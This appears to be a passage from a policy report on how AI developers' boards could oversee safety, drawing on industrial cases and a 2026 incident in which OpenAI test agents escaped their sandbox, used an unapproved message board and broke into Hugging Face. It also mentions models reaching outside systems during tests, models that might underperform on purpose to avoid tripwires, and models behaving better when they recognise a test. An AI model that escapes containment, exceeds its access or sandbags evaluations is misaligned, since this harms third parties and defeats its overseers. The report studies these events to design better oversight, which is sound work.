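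OSHA partly tested the voluntary effort when it began detailed inspections of refineries across the country in June 2007. By late August 2008 it had finished 37 of the 81 planned inspections and issued citations in 26 of those 37. Mike Marshall, who coordinated the work, said inspectors were finding "more deficiencies than we expected". Equipment maintenance and hazard analysis were among the most common problems, as they had been at BP.

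The high share of refineries with citations shows that reading about BP had not been enough to bring the industry into compliance. It doesn't show that the audits were useless, because nobody compared refineries that had audited themselves with those that had not, and some of the faults may already have been listed for repair. OSHA also put little financial pressure on the industry. As of June 2008 it had issued 344 process safety citations to refiners and contractors, with proposed penalties averaging about $6,250 each. It also exempted refineries in a voluntary scheme that chose its members partly for their low injury rates, the measure BP had wrongly relied on.

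### Davis-Besse as a near miss

The corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant hurt nobody, yet it drew a stronger response than many fatal accidents. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. The NRC kept the reactor shut for about two years and fined the owner, FirstEnergy, more than $5 million, a record for the agency. It allowed a restart on the condition that outside assessors examine operations, engineering, the correction of faults and safety culture every year for five years, according to the NRC's *EA-03-214*. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* says the agency reviewed 20 of these assessments and continued its own extra inspections until 2009.

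The response also affected companies that had not had a near miss. The NRC ordered every plant with a vulnerable reactor vessel head to inspect it for leaks and cracks, and many of them then installed new heads made of more crack-resistant alloys.

In 1993 the NRC and the industry considered whether a leaking nozzle could cause extensive corrosion, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). They thought it unlikely because they expected someone to notice the leak before it did much damage. The near miss at Davis-Besse in 2002 made them take the danger seriously, and the NRC already had the leverage to act.

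Unusually, there is direct evidence that part of this response worked. In 2010, a year after the NRC closed its order on outside assessments, staff at Davis-Besse found cracks in the nozzles of the replacement head during a mandatory inspection. The NRC concluded that without the inspection, the cracks could have led to a situation like the one in 2002. This is much weaker evidence that the safety culture assessments worked, because staff had to inspect the nozzles whatever their attitude to safety.

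### Oversight from the first ship

The US Navy's reactor programme began its safety work with its first nuclear-powered vessel, without waiting for an accident. By 2003 its reactors had run for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. If each reactor had a one in 1,800 chance of an accident per year, a record this long would have had only about a 5 percent chance of occurring, so the true risk was probably lower.

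The Columbia investigators compared this programme, Naval Reactors, with NASA. At Naval Reactors, the engineers who set technical requirements were independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and a manager could not waive a requirement without them. The director served for at least eight years, which helped the programme keep what it had learned. Since 1996 Naval Reactors had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger disaster, while NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers.

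Although the Navy planned ahead for reactor accidents, it did not deal as strictly with flooding until after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. It started SUBSAFE, its programme for protecting submarines against flooding, two months later.

A private company can't easily copy Naval Reactors, which has no investors pressing for earnings and owes some of its safety record to good reactor design. But a powerful customer can supply some of the same leverage. The US Air Force has the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, check a rocket's design, hardware and launch preparations before it flies. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2.9 percent of the launches checked this way failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches, though some of the gap may reflect differences between the rockets.

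Legislators can also create leverage in advance, but its effect depends on what they require. When Congress made banks set up risk committees, the banks that didn't already have one showed no fall in risk. The NRC's order after Davis-Besse required plants to inspect specific pieces of metal, which left managers much less room to comply only on paper.

### Why successful prevention is hard to see

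If workers at Davis-Besse had found and repaired the leaking nozzle in 1999, few people outside the industry would have heard about it. Directors would have seen the cost of the repair but not the accident it prevented. Success can also make people careless. Polidoro thinks that when a company prevents a repeat of its last failure, it gets a false sense of security and relaxes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*

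NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between the Challenger and Columbia disasters. Counting Columbia's last flight, it had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about one in 57. Even with that risk on every flight, there was roughly a one in five chance of 87 safe missions in a row, so managers could easily mistake good luck for a safe vehicle.

Useless committees benefit from the same uncertainty. Their supporters can credit them for every year without an accident and, after an accident, argue that it would have been worse without them.

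A committee's findings are better evidence of whether it works than the company's accident record is. Suppose a working committee uncovers a serious hidden fault in half of all years, and one that has become a formality does so in one year out of 20. An observer who thought the two equally likely, then saw three years without such a discovery, should put the chance that the committee works at only about 13 percent. Ten years without an accident would be much weaker evidence.

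The figures are invented. A very safe plant would also have fewer faults to find. Committee members could present trivial findings as serious, so someone independent has to judge the findings. This judgment was fairly easy at Davis-Besse in 2010 because the NRC could examine the cracks.

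## How AI developers' boards have overseen safety so far

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a board safety committee two years before its models broke into another company's computers. Its record is therefore an early test of whether oversight set up before an incident works at an AI developer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, instead created a trust that chooses directors. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI leave most safety decisions to managers.

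### How OpenAI's committee became independent

The directors of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research laboratory, did not always know what its staff were doing. Helen Toner, a former director, said in a 2024 podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024. The committee included four directors, one of whom was Altman, and five senior technical employees, among them the heads of safety systems and security. It was therefore reviewing its own members' work. It could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), so it could not stop any of that work itself.

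Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024. In *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, Morris (2024) attributed his departure to concern about conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general, Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

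### What two attorneys general added

In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, but on conditions, most of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

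- The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and a contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the safety information its directors get.
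- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

OpenAI must also notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. No public official was responsible for enforcing the order that created Massey's safety committee.

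O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Outsiders cannot check how far those powers reach. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out in a review of the agreements that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

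### Two formal requests for delay

When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever stopped a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. But in May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up models "many other times as well". He said the company had not pushed back.

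Kolter's testimony is good but limited evidence that the committee was functioning. He was under oath and described decisions that changed. Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

### What the committee knew about the July 2026 incident

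In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were working as agents, taking many steps without a person directing each one. They escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

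The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from the coalition's review.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that they did not need to stop it |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and then resumed testing |
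| July 11 | Agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose models were behind it |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its own models to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role and said the committee was overseeing the review |

The last entry is the earliest public sign that the committee knew anything about the problem. In that statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls. Staff had first noticed the agents' behaviour about eight weeks earlier. The committee may have heard about it sooner, but OpenAI has not said so, and its long August account does not mention the committee.

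OpenAI admitted that the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If the managers in charge of the response had not been told, the part-time directors probably had not been briefed by then either.

The way OpenAI reported to the committee may have contributed. The committee's mandate covers the development of models as well as their release, but the briefings OpenAI promised in 2024 were about major releases. A model that staff planned to use only for research could be trained and tested without triggering a briefing.

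OpenAI's defence rests mostly on how it responded. It disclosed its role a day after discovering it, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. It paused two weeks of training on models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Its summary does not specify when directors must hear about an alert.

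The committee soon had to decide whether to release Astra, OpenAI's next major model. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, so it slowed the model's development as its safety policy required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra at the start of September. The committee had the final say, but by September 10 Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

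### Staff, overlapping boards and a new member

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time for the committee. In September the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The California agreement allowed the Foundation to demand staff at the company's expense, so if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation is partly responsible.

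Nine of the 11 Foundation directors who make that choice also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreements' first year. In both roles they must ignore investors' interests on safety matters, but they also decide what counts as a safety matter. The *Report Card* also lists business ties that could affect directors' judgment. D'Angelo, for example, has owned shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The overlap between the boards does have an advantage, because it is harder for the company to hide its plans from directors who approve them.

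By late October 2026, OpenAI had to have a second director who, like Kolter, served only on the Foundation's board. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He also advises the federal office that tests AI models, but will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

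In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. The *Report Card* dismissed the appointment as looking like a public relations move. That seems unfair, because a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen a less alarmed director. But one more expert does not solve the staffing problem, and Christiano asked the public to judge developers by results that outsiders can verify.

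### The dismissed researchers and the outside assessors

In October 2026 the committee received a letter from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press, wrote that they had followed the company's norms when working with outside groups, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI said it had fired the three for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

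Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. According to the letter, Balesni had been discussing his work on industry-wide safety commitments with board members, which is encouraging because it means some directors were hearing from researchers directly. But if employees believe such contact can get them fired, the committee will hear less from them, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

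The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI began a pilot with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for on-site work, conversations with employees, disputes and publication. The pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman offered, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These assessors are the closest thing OpenAI has to an independent monitor, but the company decides how much they can see.

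### OpenAI's two sets of safety rules

OpenAI's main voluntary commitment is its Preparedness Framework, which describes the tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. In May 2026 the company also published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and Europe. The coalition's critics consider it a weaker copy of the first. The older framework provides for stopping development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and it covers models that only employees use. The newer one has no such rule and applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases. Only a breach of the newer framework can bring penalties under California law.

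The older framework was also incomplete. OpenAI had planned to specify safeguards for critically dangerous models before building any, but had not done so when Astra approached that level. It promised an update in August. To its credit, the company did slow Astra down, as the framework required. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

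### Anthropic's trust and its promises

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors and eventually a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic said that trustees also get advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

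The trust's strength is that it can eventually replace most of the board, which oversees the chief executive. Its weakness is that, unlike OpenAI's committee, it has no formal role in approving each model, and its right to hear about major corporate changes does not entitle it to hear when a safety test has gone wrong.

Several of Anthropic's tests went wrong in 2026. Its models got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake left the models connected to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had real-time monitoring, but because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, nobody had set it up to watch for this, CTech reported. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during its own cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according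 to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's defenders can point out that its models had not escaped from a sealed environment, as OpenAI's had, while critics can reply that a properly run test would not have given them the chance to reach outside systems.

Anthropic's best-known voluntary commitment was to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors pressed ahead. His argument is serious, because a pause by the more careful companies could leave the most dangerous work to the others. But if a promise to pause depends on what rivals do, directors have no firm commitment to enforce.

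On November 18, a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the February decision.

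Twelve days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Still, Anthropic gave up valuable time without being ordered to, which most of the industrial companies never did. But the announcement came from the chief executive, and the people who can start a voluntary pause can usually also end it.

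### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and many other businesses. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Council members know the technology well, but they are employees, so this is management review, not board oversight. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

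Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, a leadership team decides on each release, and Meta promises to stop developing a model if it cannot reduce the model's critical risks. Meta has argued that releasing models openly lets outsiders find faults in them. Its directors have limited power over Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, because he controls a majority of shareholders' votes. Meta has also reported that its models gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests.

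Microsoft comes closer to board oversight, because one of its board committees reviews its policies on responsible AI. It also shared a Deployment Safety Board of managers from both companies with OpenAI. In 2024 Microsoft acknowledged to *The New York Times* that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's prior approval. The test was small and added the model to only some search results, but it showed that staff could bypass the review.

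xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Researchers at rival companies criticised it in 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. It published one the following month, along with a risk management framework that makes named employees responsible for particular risks.

### What the law requires of boards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and describe the internal governance that ensures they do. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't require a board safety committee, but developers must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors don't receive reports in which they are accused. If this had worked as intended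 at OpenAI in June 2026, an employee worried about the agents could have reached the board without going through a manager.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of 15 days. Both laws define incidents narrowly. In California, for example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like OpenAI's. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

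Boards face more demands in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign the code should make a board committee, or a suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing these risks. They should also assign someone to check that the controls work, and provide enough staff and money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes these provisions, and Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the law.

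### Who could stop an AI developer

Officials in the United States responded to the Hugging Face incident mainly by seeking information. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these inquiries stopped a model, but they may lead to penalties.

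Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month. Some lawyers think the law's exemption for research also exempts internal tests, the activity that caused the trouble.

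Three proposals in the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None had become law by early December 2026.

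## Designing board safety oversight at an AI developer

A board can widen its safety committee's mandate, hire staff for the committee and decide who must report incidents to it without waiting for a new law or a disaster. Each of these choices has drawbacks, though, and a board that ignores the drawbacks may end up with a committee that managers bypass.

### Covering models that only employees use

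BP's refinery monitor had no authority over the well that blew out in 2010. A board committee that reviews only model releases leaves a similar gap, because most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee should have authority over a model as soon as anyone inside the company starts using it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that a team of employees test each highly capable model before the company uses it, particularly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. An independent board would read the results and decide which employees, if any, could use the model and for what. It could also review usage every day and ask outside experts for a second opinion. Other industries already face oversight before they release a product. An American laboratory, for example,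 must register with the government before it can possess ebolavirus, even if it never plans to sell anything. Rules on AI, however, apply mainly when a company releases a system, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

Developers train many versions of a model, so a committee that had to approve every one would either delay research or start approving them without review. The proposal limits the work with "tripwires", which trigger extra safeguards only if tests show a dangerous ability. But a model that deliberately did badly on the tests would not set off a tripwire. A rule based on access would be a useful backup. For example, the developer could require approval for any model that can reach the open internet or change the company's own code, whatever its test results.

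### A safety chief and staff who work for the committee

Massey's safety vice president reported to the chief executive, although a court had ordered otherwise. To prevent this at an AI developer, the board's safety committee should hire the safety chief, set their pay and be the only body that can dismiss them. Managers may then treat the safety chief as the board's informant and leave them out of early decisions, so the safety chief also needs a guaranteed seat in management's meetings.

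Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued for a separate team of auditors who report to the board. The head of audit would tell directors how far to trust the risk officer's assessment of a model's dangers. Schuett expected auditors to find weak safety practices, correct the board's understanding of the risk and give whistleblowers a place to report concerns. Auditors could also check whether the developer keeps its promises to pause. A pause is extremely expensive, so the people who apply the rule have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend the meetings where they make that decision and interview the staff involved. When Schuett wrote, no frontier AI developer appeared to have such a team.

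*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what these auditors might examine. Audits of governance, such as who can approve a release, cost the least, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss a technical failure. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had written policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach but had left known weaknesses unpatched. TEPCO's committee similarly relied on the company's account of itself, whereas PG&E's court-appointed monitor sent people to inspect the trees. An AI developer could allow similar direct checks by letting the committee's staff read incident records and test logs without asking a manager.

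This creates a security risk, because everyone who can see sensitive material can also leak it or lose it to a hacker. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists but lets only employees see the most sensitive files. They cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. METR worked mainly from the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect the underlying evidence, which protected Anthropic's secrets but meant that METR had to rely on what the company told it.

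Money should be a smaller obstacle. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimated that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Ten of them would cost about $10 million a year, or 0.05% of the value of OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras.

### Directors who can question the evidence

Before the Macondo blowout, BP's safety committee had nobody from offshore drilling who might have spotted the missing figures. Schuett listed several reasons why tests of AI models can mislead, and each suggests a question for a director to ask:

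- Which dangerous abilities did nobody test for?
- How well do results in the laboratory predict what the model does in real use?
- Did the people who built the model also interpret the tests?
- Could the model have been pretending to behave?

A director with no technical background can ask these questions but may not be able to judge the answers. People who can judge them have often worked for a developer or own shares in one, so a board that wants expertise may have to accept some conflicts of interest and disclose them. Expertise is also not enough, as the former coal executives on Massey's committee showed. Thomas thought the board of a possible industry regulator needed people with judgment and practice at challenging others more than eminent scientists. A company's committee probably needs at least one technical expert and at least one person with that judgment and practice.

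### What to publish, and when a monitor should leave

California's consumer advocates could use the findings of PG&E's state monitor because the monitor published them. An AI developer's committee could report publicly twice a year on how often it asked for a delay, whether managers agreed, and how long it took to learn of each serious incident. Details that would help a hacker could go to a government agency instead. Publication may make employees less frank and give shareholders material for lawsuits. A committee could also improve its figures by requesting trivial delays.

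Stock exchanges may ask for something similar. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has proposed rules that would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI safeguards and a public report, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

Companies should also publish what they asked an outside reviewer to examine. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face incident. Their 91-page analysis could therefore explain how the agents carried out the attack, but not why so few people had learned of the late-May warning signs.

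Outside monitors usually leave on a fixed date. PG&E's court-appointed monitor left while the company still had a large backlog of repairs. An AI developer's monitor could instead stay until the company passed, say, six unannounced drills in a row. In each drill, the monitor would plant a harmless fake incident and time how long the news took to reach the committee. A company that handles 70 percent of incidents properly would have only a 12 percent chance of passing the first six drills, compared with 74 percent for a company that handles 95 percent properly.

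A monitor who is paid for as long as the job lasts has a reason to keep giving the company failing marks, and managers may learn to recognise the drills. A court or regulator should therefore decide when the monitor's work is finished.

### Someone outside who can stop the work

Japan's nuclear regulator got TEPCO to repair its detectors quickly by keeping the plant shut. A board committee lacks that independence, because the people who gave it power can usually take it away. *AI Behind Closed Doors* makes this point about the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman. One safeguard is to require the committee to tell a public authority within a day if managers or the full board overrule it on safety.

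In the United States, it is unclear who should receive that message. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to check that developers follow their safety frameworks. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

The federal government has shown it can stop a model, but it improvised the process. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model, Thomas reported, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. The main drawback of giving an outside authority this power is that officials may use it for political reasons or without understanding the model. Publishing the conditions for stopping and restarting work and allowing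 appeals would reduce that risk.

### A test that goes wrong on a Monday

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing the hacking skills of a research model it does not plan to release. On Monday at 9 a.m., an automatic alert shows that an agent has left its isolated environment and used a stolen password on another company's server.

| When | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | An engineer blocks the agent's way out and lets the test continue | The engineer stops the test, as the rules require after any escape, and calls the safety chief |
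| Monday afternoon | The security team rebuilds the damaged system, which erases the agent's messages | The safety chief calls the committee's chair, and the committee's staff copy the records before repairs begin |
| Monday evening | Only the security team knows | The committee meets by phone and gives its first orders |
| Wednesday | The safety chief finds out and tells the head of research, who considers the problem solved | The committee's staff find two earlier escapes that nobody had connected |
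| The next Monday | Testing continues | The committee hears from managers and an outside specialist, then decides whether testing can restart |
| Seven weeks later | The committee reads one line about it in its quarterly papers | The committee checks that the repairs have worked |

Under the weak design, the directors learn of the incident from the head of research, who had already decided it was minor. They can ask for a report or delay a release, but this model was never going to be released. Under the strong design, they learn of it on the first day from someone managers cannot dismiss. That evening they order the company to keep the model switched off, preserve all records and warn the other company. If the chief executive refuses, the committee tells the regulator, which can enforce the order.

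Parts of the weak design resemble what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI reported that its repairs after the July 5 outage had the side effect of clearing the agents' message board before the leaders in charge had learned of it. An employee may not realise that something odd is serious, so the duty to report should depend on an event that anyone can recognise, such as a model reaching the internet without permission. The strong design still fails if the alert fails, as Anthropic's monitoring did during the company's own tests.

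A strict rule will produce false alarms. If it produced 40 alarms a year, 38 of them false, and each false one stopped a test for six hours, the company would lose 228 hours of testing, or nine and a half days. Most developers could tolerate that. Stopping the largest training run 38 times would be far more disruptive, so the automatic stop should cover only the test involved, and the committee should decide on any wider stop.

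### Proposals for an industry body

A committee sees the incidents at one company, whereas INPO shares each incident with every American nuclear plant. After the Macondo blowout, the White House commission on the spill considered recommending a similar body for oil companies, alongside strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager used aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary bodies can direct AI developers' expertise and money toward safety. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) was more cautious, arguing that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient but could build much of what formal regulation would later need. AI developers already have one voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, which includes every major American developer except xAI. Lawfare pointed out that the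 forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervision.

In 2026 the discussion turned to a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). This private body writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for AI that would vet models before release and slow the whole industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

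Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start a standards body by early 2027 without federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, which cites a report in The Information. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The new body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has said how it would enforce those standards.

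Under Thomas's stronger version, all frontier AI developers would have to follow the body's rules, and independent members would outnumber industry members on its board by two or three. A government supervisor would approve the rules and could write its own if the body failed to act. Inspectors would examine models that only employees use. Each developer's safety officers would be able to contact the body's board directly and could need a licence from the body. The licence would also help a company's own committee, because a safety chief who lost the job for reporting an incident would still have a credential that other developers recognised.

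Thomas's argument depends on the supervisor, since he thinks the industry would write good rules mainly because it would prefer its own to the government's. The body that the three companies are planning is not backed by a threat of government rules. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, drew a similar lesson from banking and would give self-regulation only a narrow role. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, is more worried about a regulator under White House control, and prefers independent standards and audits that build on the companies' existing safety systems. The Fable 5 episode gives that worry some support. But at Peach Bottom, even with INPO's oversight, the company changed course only after a government regulator shut the plant.

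### How far the industrial comparison holds

AI has few measures like the thickness of a pipe, which an inspector can compare with an agreed minimum. The Institute for Security and Technology, in a critique of OpenAI's June 2026 policy proposals, found that most of the necessary measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessors did not exist yet. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Directors can still track the company's own conduct, such as how many safety fixes are overdue and how often staff skip a required test. But managers could meet targets for these figures without reducing the danger, as PG&E did with its mileage targets.

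AI also changes faster than nuclear plants do. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model appears about every 110 days, so six or seven would come out in the two years between INPO's visits to a plant. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks. A yearly audit can work for reporting lines and voting rules, which change slowly, but checks on the models themselves would have to be much more frequent or partly automatic.

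Competition among developers weakens the case for an INPO for AI most. As Reddy explained in an essay on insurance and AI, American law makes every nuclear operator help pay for a major accident at any plant, which gives each company a financial stake in the others' safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also describes the backlash that a country's whole nuclear industry has faced after a major accident. An AI catastrophe would probably bring strict rules for every developer too, but a smaller incident may only send customers to a rival. Developers therefore share an interest in preventing the worst accidents but have less reason to help each other with near misses, which INPO learns from most often. Shared liability or a common insurance fund could give them a reason to help.

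Finally, the worst AI hazards have no accident history. The nuclear industry could study a melted core and a corroded reactor lid, while AI developers have only a few incidents, most of them from 2026. A committee can't use past cases to estimate the chance of losing control of a model, and experts' estimates differ widely. The industrial record is a better guide to who should report to whom, and who should be able to stop work, than to which technical danger should most concern directors.

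### Objections

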